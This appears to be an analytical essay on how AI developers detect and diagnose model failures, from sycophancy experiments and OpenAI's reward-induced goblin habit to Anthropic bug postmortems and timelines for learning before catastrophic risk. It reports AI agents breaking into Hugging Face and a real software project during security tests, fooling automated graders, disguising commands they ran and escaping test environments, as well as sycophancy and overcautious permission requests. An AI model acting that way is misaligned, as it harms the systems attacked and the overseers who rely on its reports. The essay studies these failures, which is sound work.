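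As with the three invented reward signals, these accounts don't necessarily conflict, because the thumbs-up signal could have been essential to the problem without being enough to cause it. An ablation would help settle this, but OpenAI's report doesn't describe one.

### Harms that take weeks to appear

Dependence on a chatbot probably takes more than one conversation to develop, so a week-long test could easily miss it. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) describes a four-week randomized experiment. OpenAI and researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology recruited 981 people to use ChatGPT daily and varied how they talked to it and what they talked about. By the end, participants were on average less lonely than at the start, but they also spent less time with other people and were more emotionally dependent on the chatbot.

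The experiment randomly assigned people to use ChatGPT by voice or by typing, which let it test whether the two had different effects. It had no group that went without a chatbot, so it couldn't show what a month with ChatGPT did to people. It could only compare them before and after, and the paper acknowledges that holidays or the season could explain the changes in loneliness and socializing.

The people who used ChatGPT most had the worst results. According to a summary from the MIT Media Lab, this is only a correlation. Heavy use may make people lonely, or lonely people may use chatbots more, much as heavy users of Office 365 see more crashes. To find out whether heavy use causes loneliness, researchers could ask a random half of participants to use the chatbot less.

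Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Three of those people died. These cases are a good reason to investigate, but without a comparison group they can't show how many of the crises would have happened anyway, or whether one version of the model caused more than another.

A company could learn more from a holdout, a small random group that keeps the old version for months after everyone else has changed. But Dmitriev, Frasca and colleagues (2016) warn in *Pitfalls of Long-Term Online Controlled Experiments* that long tests can suffer from survivorship bias. If a flattering model drives away skeptical users in its first month, those who remain will be the ones who enjoy flattery, and average satisfaction will rise. The company can avoid this bias by following everyone it originally assigned, but people who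 have left are hard to survey. A longer test also isn't always more precise. At Bing, the uncertainty about sessions per user hardly shrank with time, so Kohavi and colleagues recommend adding more users per day rather than running the test longer.

Users' preferences are unlikely to reveal harm that develops slowly. OpenAI later tested summaries intended to help ChatGPT recognize risks that become clear only over time, including self-harm. In everyday chats, users had no meaningful preference between answers with and without the feature. That is a good result for a safety measure that shouldn't disrupt ordinary use, but it also means that a preference test would probably not show if the feature stopped working.

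OpenAI promised in its May report to test for sycophancy before release and to block launches over bad behavior even when A/B results look good. It has since added tests of emotional reliance, described in its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). User preferences still help train the part of GPT-5 that chooses which model answers a question, although the *GPT-5 System Card* also lists measured correctness as a signal. An internal memo in October 2025 set a goal of raising daily users by 5 percent by the end of the year, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries.

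### Experimenting on users

Few people would object if a company tested two button colors on them without asking. Kohavi and colleagues note in their overview that some people in medicine regard comparisons of minor changes to usual care as quality improvement rather than research, and that random assignment alone doesn't necessarily change that. A change to a chatbot's personality is harder to see as minor when people rely on the chatbot for advice about their health or marriage.

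One argument for testing anyway is that a company that is going to release the model regardless does less harm by testing it first. In the sample size calculation, a test that can detect a doubling in the rate of harmful conversations, from 1 to 2 in 10,000, exposes users to about 24 extra harmful conversations from the new version. If the company released that version to everyone without a test, it would cause another 24 for every 235,000 conversations, and nobody might ever find out.

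That argument doesn't apply if the company already has good reason to expect the harm, because it could choose not to release the model. Doctors who run trials are supposed to be unsure which treatment is better. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that training chatbots to keep people coming back carried risks, and that some of the harm "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". If staff have a specific worry, a company should at least try the model on simulated conversations first. It can also decide in advance to stop an A/B test on weaker evidence of serious harm than the usual 5 percent standard requires. This would end some tests of harmless models by mistake, but usually that would only delay a release.

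Asking for consent would help too. OpenAI has proposed an optional "alpha" phase in which volunteers try a model before its release. Volunteers may be more robust or more enthusiastic than other users, so their experience might not predict everyone else's. The company could still compare the old and new versions fairly among volunteers by randomly assigning them to one or the other.

Ending a test can also hurt people. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with the less flattering GPT-5 in August 2025, some users felt they had lost a friend. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* argues that companies should give people at least several months to move to another model, except where there is a risk of catastrophic harm. A test long enough to show whether a model makes people dependent might make some of them dependent, and the company would then have to decide whether to take the model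 away.

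## Incident reports from AI developers

A company can use an A/B test to judge a change it already has in mind, but when a fault turns up in a model that millions of people are using, engineers have to work backward from complaints, often without knowing which of their own changes to suspect. A few developers have published accounts of these searches. The accounts are weaker evidence than experiments, but they record what the developers' staff believed before they found a cause and what changed their minds.

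### OpenAI's goblins

In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that ChatGPT had become oddly familiar with them. Staff checked its answers for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked them to include those words. OpenAI found that use of "goblin" had risen 175 percent since the launch and "gremlin" 52 percent. The increases didn't look alarming at the time. If 4 answers in 100,000 had mentioned a goblin before the launch, for example, a 175 percent rise would bring the number to only 11. OpenAI doesn't describe looking for a cause at this stage, so it had no explanation yet.

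The creatures became much more common with GPT-5.4, and staff then looked at where they appeared. Nerdy, one of the personalities users could choose in ChatGPT, accounted for 2.5 percent of all responses but 66.7 percent of all mentions of goblins. Mentions of goblins were about 78 times as common per response with the Nerdy personality as without it.

OpenAI concluded that the habit wasn't just a broad internet trend, because a trend should have spread more evenly. But the figures still fit several explanations. The Nerdy system prompt included an instruction to use language playfully, which might have led the model to mention goblins without any fault in training. People who choose a nerdy chatbot may also talk more about fantasy games.

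Staff already suspected that personality training was causing the mentions of goblins, because these had increased from one model to the next. They used Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, to compare answers with and without creature words that the model had written to the same tasks during reinforcement learning. In 76.2 percent of the datasets, the reward signal meant to encourage the Nerdy personality gave higher scores to the answers with creature words. Because the compared answers were to the same tasks, the result can't be explained by some tasks inviting more goblins.

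OpenAI doesn't give the number of datasets. The smallest number that yields 76.2 percent is 21, with creature words scoring higher in 16 of them. If the reward had no connection with creature words and the datasets were independent, creature words would score higher in at least 16 of 21 datasets about 1.3 percent of the time. Someone who checks dozens of reward signals might well find one this suspicious by chance, but that is less of a concern here because staff suspected the personality training before they ran the comparison.

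A correlation between a reward and a word is also better evidence of causation than most correlations, because reinforcement learning makes whatever appears in high-scoring answers more common. Even if the reward favored playful answers in general and goblins just tended to appear in them, training would still have made goblins more common.

Goblins also appeared without the Nerdy prompt, even though training had applied the reward only with it. OpenAI tracked both conditions during training and found that mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in each. For example, if the rate tripled from 10 to 30 per thousand answers with the prompt, it might triple from 0.1 to 0.3 without it. OpenAI concluded that the habit had transferred from answers with the prompt to answers without it.

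OpenAI's later training may have reinforced the habit. Developers often reuse a model's own answers as examples for fine-tuning, and OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. The data also mentioned raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons suspiciously often, although most mentions of frogs were legitimate. A habit that gets into such data can survive after the developer removes the reward that started it.

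This account is plausible, but something else in the same training, such as another reward, could have raised the rate in both conditions. Repeating the training without the Nerdy reward would separate these explanations, and the result would be easy to measure by counting mentions of goblins, but OpenAI doesn't report having done this.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and mentions of creatures in answers from GPT-5.4 Thinking fell. They would have fallen whether the prompt or the reward was the cause, because the setting that produced two-thirds of the goblin mentions was gone. GPT-5.5 provides better evidence because it never had a Nerdy personality. It still mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4, so the Nerdy prompt can't be the whole explanation. The increase fits OpenAI's account, since GPT-5.5 was already in training when staff found the cause,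 but another, undiscovered cause could also explain it.

A model trained from the start without the reward would be a better test, but OpenAI's account gives no figures for one. Even that result might be hard to interpret, because OpenAI both removed the reward and filtered out training data containing creature words. The filter would probably reduce mentions of goblins whatever had caused them.

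### Three bugs in one month

The goblins came from training, but users can't easily tell a habit in a model from a fault in the systems that run it. In early August 2025, some users of Anthropic's Claude models began to report worse answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) attributes the decline to three separate infrastructure bugs.

| Bug | Started | Fixed or reversed | Models affected |
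|---|---|---|---|
| Some requests went to servers set up for very long texts | 5 August | 4 to 18 September, depending on the platform | Sonnet 4 |
| A wrong setting caused stray characters and obvious errors in code | 25 August | By 2 September | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 |
| New code triggered a fault in a compiler, which translates programs into instructions for chips | 26 August | From 4 September | Haiku 3.5, possibly Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 |

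At first, Anthropic's staff couldn't distinguish the complaints from the normal variation in user feedback. The first bug initially affected about 0.8 percent of requests to Sonnet 4. If users complained about an affected answer five times as often as about a normal one, total complaints would rise by only about 3 percent. A company that usually gets 1,000 complaints a week would get 32 more, which is about as large as the expected random variation.

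On 29 August, engineers made a routine change to how they spread requests among servers, which accidentally sent more requests to the wrong servers. In the worst hour, two days later, the bug affected 16 percent of requests to Sonnet 4. Under the same assumption, complaints in that hour would have been 64 percent above normal. Anthropic noticed the jump in negative reports but didn't immediately connect it with such an ordinary change.

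The reports also contradicted each other. Once the system had sent someone's request to the wrong server, it tended to send their later requests there too, so one person could keep getting bad answers while a colleague saw nothing wrong. The other two bugs produced different symptoms on different platforms. A general complaint that Claude had become worse could have come from any of the three bugs, but a Thai word in the middle of an English answer pointed to a fault in how the system chose words. According to Anthropic, specific examples from users helped its engineers isolate the bugs.

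The company's evaluations had missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Engineers also had limited access to conversations that users hadn't reported. This protected users' privacy but kept engineers from seeing many of the bad answers.

### A workaround that hid a deeper fault

The compiler bug had a longer history. A model writes by calculating a probability for every possible next token and picking one of the more likely ones. In December 2024, Anthropic's engineers discovered that their software for Google's TPU chips occasionally dropped the most probable token when the model was set to choose without randomness. They added a workaround.

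By August 2025, they believed they had found the cause. Some steps in the calculation used less precise numbers than others, so two steps could produce different results for which token was most probable. On 26 August, they released code that corrected this, and they removed the workaround because it no longer seemed necessary.

The software had a second fault. To save time, it used an approximate method to find the most probable tokens, and this method sometimes returned completely wrong results. The workaround had unintentionally been preventing these errors too.

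The engineers were right about the mismatch in precision but wrongly assumed it was the only problem the workaround had been solving. Like the company that never turned off its security filter, they couldn't observe what the workaround prevented while it was in place. Even a trial without the workaround could have missed a fault that occurred only for certain models and certain numbers of requests processed together.

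This bug was also hard to isolate once the engineers suspected it. Whether it appeared depended on which operations ran before or after it, and even on whether debugging tools were on. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time. The engineers eventually wrote a short program that reproduced the fault and sent it to the method's developers. The program gave correct results on ordinary processors, which is strong evidence that the fault lay in how the method ran on the chips.

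The evidence that this fault affected users varies by model. Anthropic confirmed that it affected Haiku 3.5. For Opus 3, it relied on complaints that were consistent with the bug. Its engineers couldn't reproduce the bug in Sonnet 4 after an extensive investigation, but they reversed the change as a precaution, which was sensible because doing so had little downside. Any later drop in complaints about Sonnet 4 couldn't be attributed to the reversal in particular, because Anthropic fixed two other bugs in that model the same month.

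### The decline of Claude Code

In early March 2026, Anthropic began investigating new complaints about Claude Code, the company's programming tool and a harness for its models. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* again names three causes.

| Change | Introduced | Reversed or fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude did less reasoning by default | 4 March | 7 April |
| A bug kept deleting Claude's earlier reasoning | 26 March | 10 April |
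| The system prompt limited the length of Claude's messages | 16 April | 20 April |

Anthropic made the first change deliberately, because Claude sometimes reasoned for so long that the tool appeared to have frozen. In its tests, a lower setting made Claude much faster and only slightly less capable. Users soon began to complain. Anthropic knew exactly what it had changed, so the difficulty was outcome ambiguity. Its engineers thought the time saved was worth a small loss of quality, but enough users disagreed that the company changed its mind.

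When someone returned to a conversation after more than an hour, the tool was supposed to delete Claude's old reasoning once, to save money and time. Because of the bug, it deleted older reasoning again on every later turn. Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had done things, and users found it forgetful and repetitive.

The faulty code had passed automated tests and several reviews by people and programs. Two unrelated experiments then made the bug harder to reproduce. One ran only on Anthropic's internal version and concerned the handling of queued messages. The other changed how the tool displayed Claude's reasoning and happened to suppress the bug in most command-line sessions, so staff could miss it even when they tested the customer version. They took over a week to find and confirm the cause.

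Anthropic later asked two of its models to review the faulty code. Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug when it had the relevant code available, while Opus 4.6 didn't. This is encouraging, but the engineers already knew which changes to give it. Anthropic also gives no figure for false alarms, and a reviewer that finds the bug is much less useful if it also flags many harmless changes.

Several weeks of internal testing had shown no apparent loss of quality from the length limits. During the investigation, engineers removed individual lines from the system prompt and ran a broader set of evaluations. One showed a drop of 3 percent for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. With many lines and many evaluations, a few such drops are likely by chance, though a similar drop in two models makes chance less likely. Anthropic reversed the change immediately. As with Sonnet 4, weak evidence was enough because the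 fix took little effort.

### What an outside user could see

Meanwhile, users were exchanging anecdotes, benchmarks and prompts to work out what had changed, as Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) describes. According to TechRadar, Stella Laurenzo, an AI director at the chipmaker AMD, analyzed more than 6,800 coding sessions, in which Claude had used its tools nearly 235,000 times. She found that incidents in which Claude gave up early, dodged responsibility or asked for unnecessary permission rose from zero in early March to around ten a day afterwards.

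In the title of her GitHub post, Laurenzo blamed updates from February. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team answered her there and in *Issue*, a Hacker News discussion of her post. He wrote that a February change, which hid Claude's reasoning from the screen, did not affect the reasoning itself.

If Cherny was right about that change, it couldn't explain what Laurenzo had measured. Anthropic's later account lists nothing from February, but it does list the reduction in reasoning on 4 March, which fits the timing of her count quite well. She appears to have detected a real decline and attributed it to the wrong update. Hiding the reasoning may have made this mistake easier, because hidden reasoning can look much like reduced reasoning.

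Anthropic's dates would have helped Laurenzo. Only the reduced reasoning was in effect from 4 to 25 March, both it and the bug from 26 March to 6 April, and only the bug from 7 to 9 April. None of the changes was in effect from 10 April until the length limits began on 16 April. Someone with her logs and a full list of changes could have compared these periods and roughly estimated each effect. Laurenzo did not have that list. Anthropic did, but its evaluations showed nothing wrong at first. Even with both, a few days of one team's work would be noisy data, and some people may have kept using an old version of the tool after the fix.

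The lack of an explanation also damaged trust. Fortune (2026) reports that users felt "gaslit" by Anthropic's response. Both sides could have been sincere, since neither internal use nor evaluations reproduced the problem at first.

Anthropic's account is strong evidence that the bug existed and damaged Claude's record of its own work. It is weaker evidence about how much discontent each change caused, because the company doesn't divide the complaints among the changes. Users had also complained that they were reaching their usage limits too quickly, and Anthropic says only that it believes the bug was responsible.

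### Faults in software and habits from training

Claude Code's problems were not caused by Claude's weights. Anthropic could tell this early on because people who used the same models directly, without Claude Code, did not have them and so served as an accidental control group. Similarly, in 2025, customers who used Claude through other companies' platforms did not encounter two of the three bugs.

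When the model's weights haven't changed, engineers can usually test a suspect line of code by running the same input with and without it. If the line is responsible, removing it should restore the old behavior. Model outputs are partly random, so engineers may need a few runs, but each takes minutes.

OpenAI couldn't easily remove the goblins from GPT-5.5. Removing the Nerdy reward would affect models it trained later, but the adjustments the reward had already caused were mixed with all the others in GPT-5.5's weights. OpenAI could have gone back to an older model, but it would have lost every other improvement. Instead, it added an instruction about goblins to the system prompt in Codex. It also published a command that removes this instruction, so users can compare the model's behavior with and without it. That comparison measures how well the instruction suppresses the habit, but provides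 no evidence about which reward produced it.

Some failures may involve both a software fault and a habit from training. Because developers reuse a model's answers as training data, a bug that produced thousands of strange answers could leave the next model with a habit of giving similar ones. Fixing the bug would then stop the strange answers in the old model but not in its successor. Engineers who had confirmed the fix might be slow to suspect the same bug when the answers reappeared.

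### The questions left open after the Hugging Face incident

Some habits are more urgent to explain than a verbal tic. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI let three outsiders examine the agents' conduct. Two worked for METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI systems, and the third was the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization.

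For *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI, reviewed about 1,300 transcripts and spoke in some depth with nine researchers. Their agreement with the company covered seven questions, including which models were involved, what instructions the agents had, and how the agents' reasoning developed. OpenAI also asked them to consider whether the nature of the test had contributed.

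The agreement did not cover how the behavior had arisen during training, how OpenAI could address it, whether the incident was part of a broader pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. Wijk and colleagues add that their scope also excluded earlier incidents from training, OpenAI's own investigation, and its plans to prevent a repeat.

A transcript can contain the reasons a model gave for an action, but alone it is unlikely to show what in training made the model likely to reason that way. Suppose one developer accidentally rewarded its models for getting high scores by any means, and another taught its models to persist but gave them too few examples of when to stop. Both sets of models might write much the same thing while breaking the same rule, but the first developer would need to change its reward and the second its training data.

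The investigators also couldn't run the main model involved, and OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either. This ruled out even the simplest experiment, which is to put the model back in a similar situation, change one thing and see whether it behaves differently.

On 28 July, the day before it reached this much narrower agreement with OpenAI, METR published a proposal for how independent researchers could investigate such incidents, according to its *Updates*. Under the proposal, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, investigators would try to trace misconduct to particular reinforcement learning runs, find out whether it had appeared suddenly, and judge whether the developer's planned remedies would address its cause.

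For this they would need to run all the models involved, interview staff, and search the training data for similar incidents. METR also suggested ablating the training data. It acknowledged that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and that a quicker, narrower one could establish basic facts first. The six days at OpenAI therefore fit METR's proposal but covered only the beginning of it.

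More access would not guarantee an answer. OpenAI's staff had full access to the training of GPT-5.1 and still took months to connect the model's mentions of goblins with a reward, although a few strange words weren't a high priority. A break-in would presumably get more attention, but it is harder to count than a word. Developers might also resist giving outsiders access because their training data and methods are valuable secrets. As a compromise, outsiders could design the ablations and the company's engineers could run them.

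Developers with access to a model can replay an incident to see how often the behavior recurs. In July, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack a real software project during a security test. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, reports that Anthropic later restarted the episode many times from the same point in the transcript. Mythos 5 began the attack again in 83 percent of these replays, compared with 0 to 13 percent for three other models.

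Since the models faced similar conditions, something about Mythos 5 made the behavior more likely. But the models presumably differed in many aspects of their training, and any of these could be responsible. The comparison may also exaggerate the gap, because every replay started from a transcript that Mythos 5 had written, and another model might be less inclined to continue a plan it hadn't begun. Finding the cause in training would require comparing versions of Mythos 5 whose training differs in only one respect.

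### What the published cases leave out

In the goblin investigation and both of Anthropic's reports, the company that made the mistake also investigated it and decided what to publish. Its investigators had records that nobody else had, but also an interest in the answer. A company would rather blame a bug it has already fixed than admit that it doesn't know why its model became worse. In both reports, Anthropic denies that it deliberately lowered the quality of its models. The bugs are a credible alternative explanation, but readers can't check the denial.

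The terms of an outside review limit how much it can help. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* on Anthropic's internal report alone. Anthropic could have redacted the review or vetoed its publication, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. Reviewers who see only the company's report can find weak arguments in it, but they are unlikely to discover a cause that the company overlooked.

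These reports also don't show how often investigations succeed. Suppose a company looks into 30 strange behaviors in a year, finds a convincing cause for 5, and publishes those 5. Every case that readers see will have an explanation. Nobody outside the companies knows how many investigations end without one, and companies have less reason to publish unsolved cases. The Hugging Face inquiry is unusual because the investigators listed the questions they hadn't tried to answer.

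Hindsight bias probably makes even the solved cases look tidier in published reports than they were at the time. OpenAI mentions one explanation it rejected, the internet trend, but any others its staff spent a week or two on would be just as useful to another developer. If ten theories fit the evidence equally well in February, the one that survived deserves more scrutiny than if it had been the only candidate.

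When developers attribute a model's behavior to something in its training, they seldom test the explanation by training the model again without it. OpenAI reports no such test for the goblins or for the flattery in GPT-4o. Kutasov and colleagues did train new models in their study of Claude's blackmail, but mostly to compare remedies. Anthropic's two bug reports suffer less from this weakness, because its engineers could change the code and check the result. Software faults are easier both to solve and to write about, so the published record may make AI developers look better at finding causes than they are.

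Written predictions would help here too. In March, for example, OpenAI could have recorded how many mentions of goblins it expected from a model trained without the Nerdy reward if that reward was the main cause, and how many if it wasn't. Publishing an annual list of unsolved cases would also let other developers check whether their models behave the same way.

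## Development speed and the time a lesson takes

OpenAI took about four months, from November 2025 to around March 2026, to trace its models' goblin habit to a reward. During that time, the company moved from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4. The explanation is probably right, but by OpenAI's account it came too late for GPT-5.5. A developer that reasons well about causes can still learn too slowly if its models change faster than it can finish an investigation.

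### Counting completed lessons

The length of one learning cycle is

$$C=t_{\text{notice}}+t_{\text{diagnose}}+t_{\text{build}}$$

where the three terms are the time it takes to notice a failure, to find its cause, and to build the fix into a model that people use. If a developer has $T$ months left before a failure could do irreversible harm, it can complete $T/C$ lessons, rounded down.

Suppose engineers take two months to notice a fault, three to diagnose it and three to build a fix. Each cycle then lasts eight months, so they can learn three lessons in two years. Suppose also that the length of task a model can do, measured by how long a skilled person would need, doubles every four months, and so quadruples each cycle. If a fault first appears in a model that does one-hour tasks, the engineers will release the fix in a model that does four-hour tasks. By the end of the third cycle, models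 will be doing 64-hour tasks.

These numbers are invented, but eight months is a plausible guess for fixing a habit that comes from training. About five months after first seeing the goblins, OpenAI still relied on a prompt instruction to limit them in GPT-5.5. Software faults are quicker to fix, and Anthropic mostly fixed its own within weeks.

Developers can also study many faults at once, so they might learn thirty things in three cycles. The limited number of cycles matters when one lesson depends on another. For example, Anthropic had to train Claude Sonnet 4.5 on test-like scenarios before researchers could discover that this training had left it misbehaving in unfamiliar situations.

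The danger presumably depends on what models can do, and the date matters only because models improve. If irreversible harm becomes possible after $k$ more doublings of task length, and each doubling takes $d$ months, then $T=kd$ and the number of lessons is

$$N=\frac{k\,d}{C}$$

again rounded down. The table assumes six doublings, a 64-fold increase.

| Assumption | Doubling time | Cycle | Time available | Lessons | Growth in task length per cycle |
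|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 4 months | 8 months | 24 months | 3 | 4 times |
| Models improve twice as fast | 2 months | 8 months | 12 months | 1 | 16 times |
| The same, with instant diagnosis | 2 months | 5 months | 12 months | 2 | 5.7 times |
| Models improve and developers learn twice as fast | 2 months | 4 months | 12 months | 3 | 4 times |
| Models improve half as fast | 8 months | 8 months | 48 months | 6 | 2 times |

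If AI doubles the speed of both developing models and studying their failures, the developer completes the same number of lessons in half the time. If development speeds up more than the study of failures, the developer completes fewer lessons over the same amount of development.

There is some evidence that AI development has sped up a lot. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and concluded in November 2026 that its progress, measured by scores on well-specified tests, had very roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of help from AI models. The blog post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* gives the range as about 1.3 to 3 times the pace of March 2024 to October 2025. If growth in task length sped up by the same factor, which METR's estimate doesn't establish,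 a developer with an eight-month cycle would complete two lessons at the bottom of that range and one at the top.

Outsiders can't properly check the estimate because Anthropic redacted the most important evidence as proprietary. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that AI is speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell exactly how much.

### Learning by releasing models

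OpenAI's 2023 essay *Planning for AGI and beyond* argued for iterative deployment, releasing a series of gradually stronger models and learning from each one. Developers then discover faults while their models are still too weak to do much damage, and everyone else gets time to adapt. Public complaints exposed the flattery in GPT-4o within days, which fits this argument.

In a 2018 essay on how quickly AI might take off, Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment research at OpenAI, argued that someone will probably build a slightly worse AI before anyone builds an extremely intelligent one. Weaker versions of the most dangerous abilities should therefore appear first, which is a reason to expect that developers will have enough chances to learn by studying how these versions fail.

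Gradual progress in this sense means that the weaker version comes first, but it might come only a few months before the stronger one. Christiano now thinks this could happen. In a podcast interview summarized in *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he estimated a one in three chance that, if nobody slows down, an AI powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year. A developer with an eight-month cycle would complete one lesson in that time. In the same interview, quoted in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, he said that risk assessment and governance are probably "not mature enough to notice when things are starting to go off the rails".

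Forecast timelines this short are still unusual. According to Mother Jones, even most people who worry about an AI takeover expect the extreme risks to be a few years away. Three years would be enough time for four lessons.

OpenAI's leaders have also become more cautious. Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* reports that Altman said it would be very bad if the world and AI companies "treated the next four years like they've treated the last four years". An essay OpenAI published on 30 November 2026 proposes requiring developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. Developers would still learn from one model before building the next, but an unfinished lesson would delay the next model, which did not happen with the goblins.

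Such a rule needs a good measure of capability. Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* reports that OpenAI favors perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, combined with other evaluations. But a model could become more dangerous without approaching the next threshold. In emergent misalignment, a few thousand training examples changed a model's character and probably did little to improve its ability to predict text.

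### Lessons that expire

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has a different objection to learning by trial and error. His 2022 essay *AGI Ruin* argues that developers must align an AI strong enough to kill everyone on the first attempt, because they can't try again after a failure as they can with a weak AI. He expects methods that worked on weak systems to fail at about that level of capability, because a far more capable AI has options the weak ones lacked, such as successfully deceiving its operators.

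In Hogarth's terms, Yudkowsky's claim is that the cases developers learn from don't match the cases they will have to judge. This is independent of the worry about too few cycles, though people often merge the two. A developer could complete a hundred lessons about weak systems and be unprepared for a strong one if none of them carries over. It could also be safe after only three lessons, if those three carry over and happen to be the ones that matter.

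In a 2022 reply to Yudkowsky, Christiano agreed that developers must succeed on the first critical attempt but rejected the idea that they can learn nothing useful from earlier failures. He thought ordinary trial and error on weaker systems would teach them a good deal about which methods work. The two disagree about how much of what developers learn from weaker systems will apply to the first critical attempt.

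How much a slowdown would help depends on how lessons expire. Suppose a lesson stays valid until task length has grown by a factor $F$ since the failure. It is then useful, after the fix comes out, for

$$d\,\log_2 F - C$$

months. With a doubling time of four months, an eight-month cycle and an $F$ of 16, that is eight months. If $F$ is 3, the result is about −1.7, so every fix is out of date before anyone uses it, however many cycles the developer completes. Slowing progress to one doubling every eight months would give each fix nearly five useful months. But if all the old lessons fail together on the day a model can first fool its overseers, a slowdown only postpones that day, unless researchers use the time to study deception itself.

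Developers often monitor a model by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works, but this method may already be losing its value. According to Business Today, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told an interviewer that it may become less effective as advanced models do more of their computation without writing it down. The outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack depended on this written reasoning, so the same investigation a few years from now might find much less.

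According to Patel, Christiano similarly thinks that repairing faulty rewards and building better graders will help for the next few generations of models, but that no single existing approach has a better than even chance of letting people control a superintelligence. He hopes that AI systems will find a solution as they improve.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that today's models can teach researchers more than the models of 2023 could. He writes that slowing down to study alignment in 2023 would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria, because models then couldn't act coherently in the world or do much deceiving. He calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight".

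Even if the models of 2023 were too primitive for researchers to learn from them about those of 2026, the models of 2026 may still be useful for learning about those of 2029. Amodei's comparison suggests why. Researchers can study a behavior once some model displays it, and models now deceive, cheat and attack computers. Lessons about deception would therefore last longer than anything people could have learned in 2023. This doesn't help with a danger that no model has displayed yet.

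### Whether there will be another clear warning

Ajeya Cotra of METR, one of the three outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack, wrote in August 2026 that it was a major warning shot and might be the last. The agents had tried hard to fool the automated program that scored them, and in about 7 percent of the transcripts an agent pretended to run one command while running another. But they had made little effort to hide from people. Cotra fears that later groups of agents could hide the evidence better, and that companies might play down what they find. Failures could then go unnoticed for a very long time.

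Developers can see warnings and still fail to use them. OpenAI has said its teams saw agents taking unexpected actions and breaking out of test environments as early as May, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*. The attack began in July. Cotra told Axios that more secure test environments alone won't solve the problem, because agents "are going to be much more capable in six months" and may have the same motives.

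Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. On an eight-month cycle, OpenAI would complete at most one lesson in that time. He also warns that the Hugging Face attack is easy to dismiss because nobody was hurt. The attack is a near-history of the kind March and his co-authors described, and people who think the existing safeguards are adequate can point out that OpenAI found and stopped the agents.

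### AI researchers that fix AI models

AI also helps people find and fix failures, as Codex did with the goblins. OpenAI's agents have improved quickly since. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that the agents' success rate on research tasks that take a person two to four hours rose from 23 percent in March 2026 to 46 percent in October. They were better at monitoring training runs (79 percent), which helps with noticing a failure, than at launching them (35 percent), which developers need to do to test a suspected cause.

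The most direct evidence comes from *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, a study by Chen, Wen and Kirchner that Anthropic published in August 2026. Claude Opus 4.8 was set to correct ten kinds of misbehavior in small open models, including flattery, deception and power seeking. Five copies of Claude worked on each kind. Each copy read a survey of earlier research and the other copies' results, then described its method in writing before seeing any scores. It trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and a separate program scored the result on three to five benchmarks. The copies could keep trying for up to 48 hours.

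The score for each benchmark was the share of the gap to perfection that the training closed:

$$\text{closed}=\frac{\text{score}-\text{baseline}}{1-\text{baseline}}$$

For example, a model that rises from 40 to 91 percent honest answers has closed 85 percent of the gap to 100 percent. Anthropic reports closing 85 percent of the gap for deception, compared with 20 percent for methods from human researchers. Chen and colleagues combined the benchmarks with a geometric mean, so a method that left even one benchmark unimproved scored zero.

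For all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that Claude hadn't worked on. The methods picked for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. On all seven failures where experienced researchers had submitted ideas, Claude's best method beat the best human one, after an average of 6.4 hours of work. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the human researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a result. Claude's figure was the best of roughly 150 scores for each failure, so luck has inflated it.

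The fixes may have had a cost. The corrected models were worse at following instructions in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. Each drop alone could be chance, since the test would catch only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. But if rises and falls were equally likely, ten falls out of ten would happen about once in a thousand tries. (Some of the ten cases started from the same model, so they aren't fully independent.)

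This study is good evidence that AI can shorten the time it takes to build a fix. It didn't test noticing a failure or diagnosing its cause. Chen and colleagues chose failures that researchers already knew how to measure, and Claude could make a model flatter people less without finding out why it had flattered them. In the eight-month example, cutting the building stage from three months to a week would shorten the cycle to about 5.2 months, which allows four lessons in two years instead of three.

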